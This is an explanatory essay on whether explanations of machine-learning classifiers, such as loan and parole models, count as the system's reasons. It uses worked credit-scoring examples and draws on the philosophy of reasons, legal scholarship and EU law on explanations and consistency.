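# Can explanations of a classifier's decisions count as its reasons, and what do consistency audits show?

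## What does it mean to ask for a classifier's reasons?

A classifier is a function that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a bank's system sorts loan applicants into high risk and low risk. For most classifiers now in use, a computer program worked out the sorting rule from past cases. No person wrote the rule down, and it exists only as a collection of numbers. People who lose a loan or a job because of such a system ask why, and companies supply various kinds of explanations. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether those explanations can be the classifier's reasons.

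In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the problem with an invented customer, Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. Her bank rejects her within minutes because a program called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. When Lucie asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of the program with about 150,000 weighted connections, the history of its training, and each step of the calculation. This information is accurate but doesn't help her. She wants to know whether the trouble was her low income, some late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter, and the bank cannot tell her.

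### How a classifier learns its boundary

To see the mechanism in a much smaller case, suppose a bank looks at only two features of an applicant, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros. Its staff have already decided six applications.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Staff decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | approve |
| B | 45 | 5 | approve |
| C | 52 | 15 | approve |
| D | 30 | 10 | refuse |
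| E | 50 | 20 | refuse |
| F | 38 | 12 | refuse |

These are labelled examples, which are cases that someone has already classified. A learning program starts from a formula with more or less arbitrary numbers, called weights. Suppose the formula is score = 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2, with approval for any score of zero or more. Applicant E then scores 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and is approved, although the staff refused E. The formula also gets D and F wrong. The program measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces it, and repeats. Once the weight on debt has reached −0.2, E scores 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, and the formula gives the same decision as the staff in all six cases. SmartCredit's training follows the same pattern, using millions of old case histories and the scores that human credit assessors had given them.

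The decision boundary separates the cases that a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in another. Here it is a straight line. On a chart of income against debt, it runs through every point where the score is exactly zero, such as an income of 20 with no debt, or an income of 40 with a debt of 10. A new applicant, Ines, earns 40 and owes 15. Her score is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so she falls on the negative side of the line and the bank refuses her.

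The six examples do not determine where the line goes. The learned line requires an income of 20 plus twice the debt, but a line requiring 16 plus twice the debt would fit the staff's decisions equally well. The first line would reject someone who earns 37 and owes 10, a kind of applicant the staff never considered, and the second would approve them. Cappelen and Dever point out that real systems can also differ in this way. Two networks trained on the same data can draw different distinctions among new cases, and the properties they detect may be radically different even when their verdicts are nearly the same.

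### One boundary, stored two ways

The bank could write its boundary down: "Approve if income is at least 20,000 euros plus twice the applicant's debt." This is an explicit representation, meaning a boundary stated as a rule or formula that people can read and consult. A clerk can apply it or quote it to Ines, and Ines can object that doubling the debt is too harsh.

A learned formula with three weights is almost as open, since one line of algebra turns it into the written rule. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts logistic regression, a common credit-scoring method that converts a weighted sum of this sort into a probability, among the models that a trained person can understand directly. Neural networks are different. They pass the inputs through layers of small calculations, each feeding the next. Here is a very small one for the same bank:

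- a = 0.3 × income − 0.6 × debt − 6, or zero if that is negative
- b = −0.5 × income + 1 × debt + 10, or zero if that is negative
- output = 1.5 × a − 1.2 × b, with approval for any output of zero or more

For Ines, a is zero, b is 5 and the output is −6, so the bank refuses her again. This network makes the same decision as the written rule for every possible applicant, yet neither the 20,000 euros nor the doubling of debt appears among its eight numbers. A patient reader could still work out the rule from them, but no one could do the same for SmartCredit, whose input for a single customer is a list of about 100,000 integers. SmartCredit's boundary is implicit, so nobody can look it up, and it shows only in which cases fall on which side.

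A bank using the written rule and a bank using the network would treat every applicant identically. It is less clear whether they would be refusing Ines for the same reason, and that depends on what a reason is.

### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers of action usually distinguish three meanings of "reason". Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. Spinach is not a good source of iron, though eating vegetables is healthy.

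A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or decision, whether or not the person took it into account. If a woman ate spinach, the fact that vegetables are healthy was a normative reason to eat it, even if she never thought of it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person relied on and saw as favouring what she did. The woman's motivating reason was that spinach is a good source of iron, which is false but is still the consideration she acted on. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why she did it, including causes she never considered. For example, she may have eaten spinach out of habit because her parents served it every week.

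A motivating reason is different from the belief behind it, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves Othello, while the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. When he deliberates, he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done, and hardly at all about his own state of mind. Similarly, the woman's belief about iron explains her meal, but what she takes to favor eating it is the iron itself.

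A good decision can also have a bad motivating reason. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it. An honest Chancellor may act for that reason, but a corrupt one may introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

Suppose a human loan officer had refused Ines. A normative reason for the refusal would be that her debts leave her too little to meet the repayments, if that is true. The officer's motivating reason would be whatever he held against her, such as the size of her debts or her accent. The explanatory reasons could include that he had her debts or accent in mind, that he was tired, or that head office had told him to lend less that month.

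Two of the three kinds of reason still apply easily when a classifier replaces the officer. Facts about Ines's finances count for or against a loan whoever or whatever decides. There are also many explanatory reasons, such as the figures entered for her, the weights, and the old decisions from which the program learned them. Motivating reasons are harder to place, because they are defined as what the decider takes to favour a decision. Baum and colleagues use a looser, functional sense that doesn't require awareness, in which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. Whether that is enough is disputed. Cappelen and Dever leave open which of the three kinds an explanation of an AI system should give, or whether it needs a new kind.

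### Three requests in one question

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for what caused the output, what the system relied on, or what justifies the decision. People don't distinguish these in ordinary speech, and a true answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, show that a single why-question can have many true answers. A car is red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because someone painted it red, and because the dealer had no other colour in stock when the owner bought it. Which answer counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. They grant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank turned down a loan, but deny that it is an explanation, since it gives the applicant no more insight than "because I said so" gives a child. On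 their account, an explanation has to be relevant to the purpose of the question and leave the hearer better able to act, but it only has to be approximately true. That standard is reasonable for everyday talk but risky for a refused applicant, who may need to know exactly which figure led to the refusal.

A small change to the example gives the requests different answers. Suppose Ines really owes 5, and a clerk typed 15. The cause of the refusal includes the typing error and the weights. The system relied on a debt of 15, which is a false consideration, like the iron in the spinach. Nothing justifies the refusal by the bank's own standard, because with a debt of 5 she needs an income of only 30 and she earns 40. Conversely, a classifier might rely on a postcode to refuse someone who could not in fact have repaid. The facts then support the refusal, but the postcode does not.

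Writers on AI and law disagree about how justification relates to the other two. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision and makes it one part of a justification, which must also show that the decision was right. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cites a looser definition, on which a justification shows why a decision is a good one and may or may not describe how it came about. The looser definition fits the postcode case better, since one can defend that refusal without mentioning the postcode. Someone who wants to know what the system relied on should therefore not settle for a defence of the result. Conversely, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a list of how much each feature contributed to an output is not yet a legal or ethical justification.

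Two kinds of tool are meant to provide evidence about a classifier's reasons. An explanation method takes a single decision and produces a statement about it, such as how much each feature contributed or what change in the applicant's data would have reversed the result. A consistency audit tests across cases whether those judged to be alike in relevant respects receive the same decision.

### Who wants reasons, and what for

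According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it and what their goal is. A loan applicant and a lender have different goals.

Ines may want a better result next time, or she may want this refusal overturned. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call these recourse and contestability. For recourse, it would help her to know that the bank would have lent to her had she earned 10,000 euros more or owed 5,000 less. To contest the refusal, she needs grounds for demanding that the bank revoke it, and the same information may not provide them. She would learn that 5,000 euros less debt would have been enough, but not that the bank has wrongly recorded her debt as 15,000 euros instead of 5,000, so the burden of finding the error falls on her. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification"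 for a separate question, whether it is defensible to use the model on the whole population of applicants. The developers and the institution bear the burden of showing that it is, but a bank could do so and still be wrong about Ines.

The operator is the employee who must act on the classifier's recommendation. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the operator is Herbert, a personnel manager who ranks an applicant named April among his top three, while an accredited hiring system leaves her off its list. The system may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have found that people with her otherwise excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without access to what the system relied on, so either choice is arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he cannot properly bear responsibility for it. They concede that a track record can sometimes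 settle the matter, but in hiring it is often hard to establish who chose well. If an explanation makes Herbert suspicious, he can check whether the system rates candidates with otherwise similar profiles similarly, which is a small consistency audit.

Courts need reasons to review decisions, and they have begun to specify which reasons they expect. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must receive a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step satisfies that duty. In the terms used above, the Court asked for what the system relied on and did not accept an account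 of causes alone.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) now governs consumer loans. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, though Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reports that implementation still varies between countries. Górski explains that, under the directive, a lender that uses automated processing must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the "logic" involved and its effect on the decision. The meaning of "logic" is unsettled. Under similar wording in the EU's data protection law, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weights that a system gives to each factor across all cases, whereas an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. The difference matters in practice because a model may give half its weight to income in general, while credit history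 decides a particular case. Górski thinks that even both together would be insufficient, and argues that the applicant should also receive a justification consisting of the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

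## Can a classifier have reasons of its own?

A bank could give Ines the kind of justification Górski wants, with facts, rules and an argument, without showing whether its classifier had a reason to refuse her. The argument would be the bank's, and a lawyer could write it after the decision. Some philosophers think classifiers have motivating reasons, or something close enough for an explanation to report. Others think talking this way misleads people about what a classifier is.

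### Beliefs and goals as a way of predicting

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that describe a system as if it had beliefs and goals. He wants to know what a person must be told to judge whether an automated decision was justified. He argues that people often don't need the fuller and more accurate account of the computation that critics say should support simple explanations.

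Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out a chess computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer follows its program line by line. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. The observer can then rank the 20 or 30 available moves and expect one of the best four or so, with far less work than the other two methods take. Zerilli holds that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour more efficiently than studying its construction does, we can simply say that it has them. He means that something in the system plays the role that beliefs and desires play when we interpret a person.

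Zerilli's parity argument starts from the fact that institutions use classifiers in place of loan officers and parole boards, who explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted. When a council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear a reason such as its wish to protect recreational facilities, not an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Human brains are also too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Zerilli therefore sees no general ground for holding neural networks to a stricter standard than people, although special features of a system could override this presumption.

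A short reason from a loan officer is useful partly because the listener can ask her follow-up questions, and because people often adjust their later conduct to fit the reasons they give. A classifier doesn't answer follow-up questions or adjust its later decisions to fit an explanation, so the listener may learn less from the same short sentence.

Zerilli also argues for such explanations without the comparison. An explanation has to be brief enough to grasp, and it has to predict the system's outputs in new cases much better than chance. These predictions test the explanation. If Ines's debt really led to the refusal, a replay with the same debt should also end in refusal. Zerilli asks that the explanation support predictions at least as good as those supported by human decision-makers' explanations, but he sets no numerical threshold because he admits that it may be impossible to measure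 how well the human explanations do. An explanation can meet his standard and still greatly simplify the internal computation, and someone who knows the field must still judge whether the cited beliefs make the decision a good one.

### The parole network

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend. He counts the 80 facts as the network's beliefs about this person. Its other beliefs are the generalisations that it picked up in training and stores in its weights. He invents three, and gives numbers for the first:

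- If the offence is more serious than 8 on a scale of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has more than a certain number of past episodes, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Zerilli predicts from these rules that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low-risk rating. The three rules agree about this prisoner but conflict over a well-behaved 30-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 9, who is high risk by the first rule and low risk by the other two. Predicting the second prisoner's rating requires knowing how the network combines its generalisations, which a list of beliefs doesn't include. Yet prisoners with mixed records like this have the most cause to ask for an explanation. Zerilli calls his rules crude and notes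 that such beliefs may hold only near a particular decision and contradict the system's beliefs elsewhere.

Zerilli cites one real tool, COMPAS, as evidence that a few beliefs can be enough. He says Dressel and Farid (2018) found it "predictable" from an offender's age and number of previous convictions, although it uses 137 variables. But *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* used those two facts to predict which defendants would reoffend, not how COMPAS would score them. The study's simple formula was about as accurate as COMPAS. However, two tools that are each right about 65 defendants in 100 could be wrong about entirely different people, and would then disagree about 70 of the 100. The study therefore doesn't show that two beliefs account for what COMPAS does, so Zerilli has no statistical example to support his claim that short explanations can predict complex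 systems.

Even a made-up list of beliefs can support a challenge. Zerilli says that if a tool treated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, that belief alone would be enough to contest the rating in law.

Goals are harder to find in a classifier than beliefs. A chess program works towards a win, and a thermostat restores a temperature when something disturbs it. A parole network only reproduces the pattern it learned, so its goal seems to be to do what it does. Zerilli responds by comparing the network with a human parole officer. You can't predict her decision from her beliefs about reoffending unless you also know that she means to assess risk honestly, since she may have a private interest in one prisoner's release. A network has no ulterior motives, so people can safely assume that its goal is to act on its beliefs. Zerilli concedes that this goal is trivial compared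 with the beliefs.

That makes the goal a harmless assumption, but it adds very little. Anyone who knows that the bank requires an income of 20,000 euros plus twice the debt can predict all its decisions. Adding that the system believes debt is risky and wants to assess risk doesn't improve those predictions. Zerilli accepts that an explanation with no mention of beliefs would be just as useful if it were as brief and accurate. His practical claim still holds, but then a useful explanation doesn't prove that the classifier has reasons.

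An explanation can also predict a system's outputs accurately while citing a consideration the system did not use. Zerilli describes a risk model that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but does not take race as an input. An explanation that cited race could predict the scores accurately. He grants that it would be somewhat misleading, since race did not determine the score, but he values it for drawing attention to the correlation. It would still be wrong as an account of what the system relied on.

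### Reasons as information that plays a role

The functional account of Baum and colleagues avoids that mistake, at least in principle. They require a reason explanation to cite information that contributed to the output, and exclude confabulations. Criminal history, but not race, could therefore be a reason for the risk model's score. The definition also separates reasons from other causes, such as the weights in the bank's formula, which help determine the refusal but are not information about Ines.

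Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert, the personnel manager who disagrees with a hiring system about April, needs reasons of this sort to find the source of the disagreement. In a factual disagreement, he and the system have different information. For example, he may think that April has more relevant work experience than the other candidates, while the system's data show that she has less. He can settle that by checking the records.

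Herbert and the system have a disagreement of relation when they start from the same facts but treat them differently. If the system marked April down because people with her strengths soon leave, checking her CV again won't help Herbert. He has to decide whether that pattern should outweigh the grades and languages he counts in her favour.

In a more complicated version, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. The system stops counting the Yale degree in April's favour, so the bribe is what Baum and colleagues call a disabler. The system also counts the bribe against her, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, a man of low moral character in this example, agrees about the degree but thinks that a family willing and able to pay bribes would be an asset to the company. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he cannot tell whether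 the bribe stopped the degree from counting, counted against her, or did both. He would object only to the bribe counting against her.

Some invented scores show that the difference is real. Suppose a Yale degree alone adds 2 points, and a degree together with a bribe gives −1. The system may have reduced the degree's value to zero and taken off 1 point for the bribe, or it may still add 2 points for the degree and take off 3 for the bribe. April's score fits both descriptions. But an applicant without a Yale degree, whose mother tried to bribe Yale and failed, would score −1 on the first and −3 on the second. A system without any awareness can therefore either cancel the value of a fact or outweigh it, and tests on further cases can reveal which it does.

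Baum and colleagues concede three obstacles to finding such reasons in a neural network. The network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, only something like a skill that works without reasoning. If there is a process, it may be spread over so many artificial neurons that people cannot find it. Even if people found it, they might not understand it, because it could have too many dimensions or use concepts that don't translate into human ones.

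Baum and colleagues answer that human reason explanations also approximate far more complex processes. They suggest that researchers could build a simpler model that behaves like the original near a given case, as the explanation method LIME does, and take the reasons from that model. If the network contains no reasoning process, they would interpret its systematic behaviour from outside. But such an interpretation can fit the behaviour and still cite the wrong information, as in the race example, so it no longer guarantees what they asked for at the start. Their account is more secure where someone can check which inputs affected the decision.

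Another question is what the information in a network means. Cappelen and Dever hold that there are no reasons without content, since a reason is always a reason that something is the case. Inputs pose little difficulty. The figure 15 in Ines's file means a debt of 15,000 euros because the bank uses that field for debts. But the small network described earlier also calculates a number b, which rises with debt and falls with income. That number might represent excessive debt, a likely default, or the chance that the bank's staff would have said no. Its place in the arithmetic doesn't determine which, so an explanation that cites "risk" as the network's reason requires more assumptions than an explanation that cites the recorded debt.

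### Graff's objections

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits a black-box model, one whose workings people cannot follow.

On causal theories, a reason explanation identifies the states that produced a person's action, such as the belief about iron that led the woman to eat spinach. On dispositional theories, it identifies how the person is disposed to act. Graff objects that a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, as when the woman takes the iron to count in favour of the meal. He finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could give rise to such an attitude. A negative weight on debt lowers Ines's score, but it doesn't follow that anything in the system regards her debt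 as a point against her.

Baum and colleagues have a reply, because they never claimed that a system's reasons involve awareness. Herbert needs to know which information counted, how strongly and in what role, and he can use these facts even if the system has no attitudes. This answers the practical problem well, but it changes the meaning of "motivating reason", and anyone who takes the term in its ordinary sense will read too much into the explanation.

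Someone could also reply that people have normative attitudes even though nobody has a settled account of how brain cells give rise to them, so the lack of such an account for classifiers doesn't prove that classifiers have none. That is fair, but we have other evidence that people have these attitudes. When the woman learns that spinach is a poor source of iron, she will probably stop eating it for that purpose, and she may feel foolish. If the bank discovers that debt is a poor guide to repayment, its classifier will go on refusing people with debts until someone retrains it.

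Research on the internal workings of neural networks might eventually supply similar evidence. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) apply a formal theory of reasons to these networks. They offer it as a step towards the philosopher David Chalmers's programme of describing an AI system's goals and models of the world in ordinary propositions. Chalmers says that broad and reliable techniques for this don't yet exist. Even a successful technique wouldn't fully answer Graff's objection, because a state inside a network can be good evidence that Ines has large debts without the network treating her debts as a ground for refusal.

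On interpretative theories, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing what was good about it from the decider's point of view, not by identifying a mental cause. *Reason explanation* (2004) likewise treats explanations as responses to why-questions. Graff draws two requirements from this approach. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further normative why-questions accurately, and the decider must have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise.

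A loan officer who cites Ines's debt can meet both. If asked why debt matters, she can say that Ines might miss her repayments, and that the bank would then lose money and Ines might lose her home. The truthful answer for the classifier is that staff refused people with similar debts in the training examples. That explains where the weight on debt came from, but it doesn't show anything good about refusing Ines.

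Zerilli would fill the gap by attributing to the network whatever beliefs and desires would make sense in a person who did the same task. But those would be the officer's concerns, and the network may not have them. In one of his own examples, a medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The probable cause is that doctors treat them more aggressively, but a system that had only the correlation could rate asthma as a good sign. An interpreter who assumed that the system believed what doctors believe about asthma would misinterpret its outputs. Zerilli accepts that surprising correlations call for a deeper explanation, and that sometimes none is available.

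The chess computer is easier to interpret because it makes many moves that fit a recognisable aim. A loan classifier only approves or refuses, which gives an interpreter much less material. Graff's second requirement therefore counts more strongly against simple classifiers than against machines in general, though his own claim is broader. In his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), he argues that present AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share the human "form of life", a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains the idea in terms of a moral community, whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible.

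### Responding to debt and having the concept of debt

The philosophical distinction between responding reliably and using concepts helps to specify what the classifier lacks. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that to credit people with knowledge is to place them in a "space of reasons", where they can justify what they say. Robert Brandom used this idea to draw the distinction in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Iron responds reliably to wet surroundings by rusting, and a trained parrot may squawk "that's red" at red things as reliably as any person. The person, unlike the parrot, knows that a red thing is coloured, that it is not also green all over, and that anything scarlet is red. For Brandom, having the concept of red means mastering inferences like these.

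On this account, people who give a reason also take on commitments, as Muhammad summarises it in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. They can lose their entitlement to what they said when something incompatible comes up, and then have to repair or withdraw it.

The bank's classifier is like the parrot in this respect. Suppose a clerk enters Ines's debt as −15. The learned formula gives 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the bank approves the loan. A loan officer would see that a negative debt makes no sense and look for the mistake. The classifier cannot infer this, nor can it infer that a debt matters less if a relative has agreed to pay it off. When the bank writes "your debts are too high", the bank and its customer supply the concept of debt.

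Brandom's standard doesn't exclude neural networks as such, since a system that could defend and correct its claims would have a better case for having reasons. The standard may also be too strict. A dog that digs for a bone seems to have a reason to dig, though it cannot defend that reason. But the dog will stop when it sees someone carry the bone away, so it responds to a wider range of facts than the bank's formula, which uses only two figures.

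### How a system would respond in other cases

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this kind of adjustment central to their theory of moral responsibility. They hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. They test a mechanism by holding it fixed and imagining different reasons. They distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant with 20,000 euros of debt but would approve the same applicant with 30,000 has not grasped how debt bears on a loan.

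The bank's classifier passes a narrow version of this test. With Ines's income at 40,000 euros, it approves her for any debt up to 10,000 and refuses her for any larger one. Baum and colleagues borrow the term "reasons-receptive" for systems that reliably track the relevant facts in this way. But the classifier can respond only to what its inputs record. If Ines has signed a contract that will double her salary next month, an officer could take that into account, but the classifier has no field for it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which is about moral responsibility, also requires receptivity to some moral reasons. The classifier has no such receptivity, so it does not qualify as morally responsible under their theory.

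Their method is still useful for the smaller question of what a system relied on. If a classifier's decisions change with the postcode and never with the debt, an explanation that cites debt is false, however sensible it sounds. This gives the functional account a test that doesn't depend on attitudes or concepts. If reasons depend only on which decisions follow from which facts, then the two banks that make the same decision about every applicant, one with a written rule and the other with a network, refuse Ines for the same reason. Fischer and Ravizza examine the mechanism that actually operates, which makes it possible to distinguish the banks, but they still judge that mechanism by how it would respond.

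A classifier can therefore have reasons in a thin sense, as information that affects its decisions in a regular way. Herbert can use these reasons to locate a disagreement, and Ines can use them to find an error in her file. Nobody can ask the classifier to defend them, so the bank is responsible for that part of ordinary reason-giving.

### What people assume when they hear a reason

Graff warns that describing outputs as reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on systems too much. People do readily explain machines by more than their mechanics. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) report a user study in which people explained what self-driving cars did by attributing purpose to them. The result may not fully apply to classifiers, because a car's purpose is easy to see as it travels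 to a destination and avoids obstacles. The study also doesn't show that people expect a car to have concerns or to answer for its choices. Zerilli could even cite it as evidence that people already explain machines in the form he recommends.

An explanation's omissions are a more direct source of false expectations. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that people may fill in the missing parts incorrectly, and that a wide variety of current methods leave some part out. If Ines reads that her debts were too high, she may assume that the bank considered what she borrowed the money for, which would be a reasonable guess if a human officer had made the decision.

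The evidence on over-reliance is less specific because it concerns explanations in general. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites earlier research in which explanations made users more confident in AI outputs without making their judgements more accurate. Whether an explanation helps depends largely on whether it lets users check that the output is correct. This evidence doesn't compare explanations worded as reasons with explanations worded as causes, so it doesn't show whether Graff's preferred causal wording would be any safer.

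Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of automated systems can provide reasons. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the motives behind a right to explanation call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. In a passage quoted on Stephen Downes's website, Taylor writes that to ask for reasons is to treat the source of a decision as a rational being. Downes adds that humans don't work that way either. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, Logins (2025) suggested that methods for explaining opaque models could improve by moving from causes to reasons.

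A bank can avoid much of the dispute by wording its explanation to a refused applicant carefully. It could tell Ines that its system used a recorded debt of 15,000 euros and would have approved her at 10,000, and then give the bank's own reasons for lending on those terms. Ines could check the debt figure whether Baum and colleagues call it a reason or Graff calls it a cause.

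## Does a reason given in one case bind the next?

When the bank tells Ines that it refused her because she owes 15,000 euros on an income of 40,000, that reason also bears on other applicants. Suppose a week later the bank lends to Tomas, who has the same income and debt. Ines can now complain even if she agrees that her debts are high. The bank has to point to another difference between them, or admit either that it got one of them wrong or that her debt was not the real reason. People routinely test stated reasons by looking at what the decider does in other cases. How much consistency they can demand is disputed, and so is whether a classifier can provide it.

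### A reason is broader than the decision

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995), and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that stating a reason commits the decider in other cases. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe it in similar cases, though other reasons may outweigh it. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, so a court that gives one has in effect announced a rule.

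Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since both lead other people to rely on what someone has said. The commitment holds by default but can be overridden. A donor who tells a friend that he supports Oxfam because it feeds starving children can still turn down a second charity that does the same, perhaps because he has run out of money. But he then owes the friend an explanation, which he would not owe if he had given no reason.

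Courts sometimes break these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled against private agreements that kept houses from buyers of particular races. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever state courts enforce it. That reason would also have covered owners who used trespass laws to remove civil rights protesters because of their race, but the Court avoided mentioning the reason in those cases. Schauer says that lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court won't follow its reason in later cases.

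Deciders have a motive to say less, because a broad reason commits them in cases they cannot foresee. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, agrees that judges should state their reasons, but argues that they may sometimes serve the law better by not setting an exact general rule.

The bank has to choose its wording too. "A debt of 15,000 euros is too high" would commit it to refusing Jonas, who owes the same as Ines but earns 60,000. Jonas scores 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 on the bank's formula, so the bank approves him. "Your income is below 20,000 euros plus twice your debt" covers exactly the applicants the formula refuses, so the bank can apply it in every case. A bank that uses SmartCredit has no such sentence, so any short reason it gives is likely to commit it to some decisions that its classifier won't make.

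A stated reason can commit a decision-maker even if it isn't what moved him. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes a widely held view that judges often sense the right result first and look for legal support afterwards, yet their opinions still create expectations about later cases. If a loan officer cited Ines's debt but really objected to her accent, she could still hold him to what he said about debt. She would need to know how he treats other applicants to find out which he relies on.

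### Commitments that others can track

Schauer thinks the commitment begins when someone states a reason. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that making a moral judgment is enough. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) argued that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must judge the same about every case with the same general features, whoever is involved. If I say that I may break a promise but that nobody else in exactly my position may, I contradict myself. To judge two similar cases differently, I have to accept that some principle distinguishes them.

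Hare insists that this is a point of logic and that no substantive moral conclusion follows from it. An officer who refuses everyone with a foreign accent, and agrees that the bank should refuse him too if he had one, is consistent. A test of consistency can therefore show that someone doesn't hold the principle he professes, but not that the principle is good.

The bank's formula automatically meets Hare's demand. The same inputs always produce the same output, so it gives −1 to everyone with Ines's figures. It is harder for the bank to keep to the reasons in its letters, because those reasons also cover people whose figures differ from hers.

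Robert Brandom holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments, which other people keep track of. He separates what speakers are committed to from what they are entitled to. *Making 'Reasons' Explicit* quotes a passage in which he says that keeping a commitment and acting on an entitlement are appropriate in different senses. Suppose an officer cites Ines's debt as a reason against her. Her colleagues can then expect her to count the same debt against Tomas. If the bank's records show that people with such debts repay as reliably as anyone else, she has lost her entitlement to the reason, but she remains committed to it until she withdraws it. Comparing her decisions would show whether she keeps to her commitment, but whether she is entitled to it depends on the repayment records.

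### When the same fact counts the other way

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thinking doesn't depend on principles. He had Hare in mind as an opponent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), which adds that Dancy's reading of Hare is open to objection. Dancy rejects the idea that a consideration that favours an act in one case must do so wherever it occurs.

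His own entry in the same encyclopedia, *Moral Particularism*, gives an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. The appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, rather than remaining a weak reason for "red" that other evidence outweighs.

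Something similar could happen at the bank. An officer refuses Ines and cites her debt of 15,000 euros. Farah has the same income and debt, but she moved to the country six years ago and has no other credit record. Her debt is what remains of a larger loan, on which she has never missed a payment. The officer then approves her and says that the debt counted in her favour, because without it the bank would not know whether she repays what she borrows.

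On Dancy's view, the officer has not contradicted himself. The debt counted against Ines and in favour of Farah, and he can say what made the difference. Dancy would call Farah's lack of any other record an enabling condition: it allows the debt to count in her favour but is not itself a reason to lend to her, since nobody lends to a person because she has no credit record.

Generalists, who think that moral judgment does depend on principles, can reply that the officer described his reason carelessly. Farah's record of repayments counts in her favour, as it would for anyone, but her debt still counts against her because it takes money from her every month. This is a good reply to the example, and it fits a view Dancy discusses, that reasons which vary between cases depend on deeper ones that don't. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* sets out a "weak particularism", which also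 allows some considerations to count for something in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

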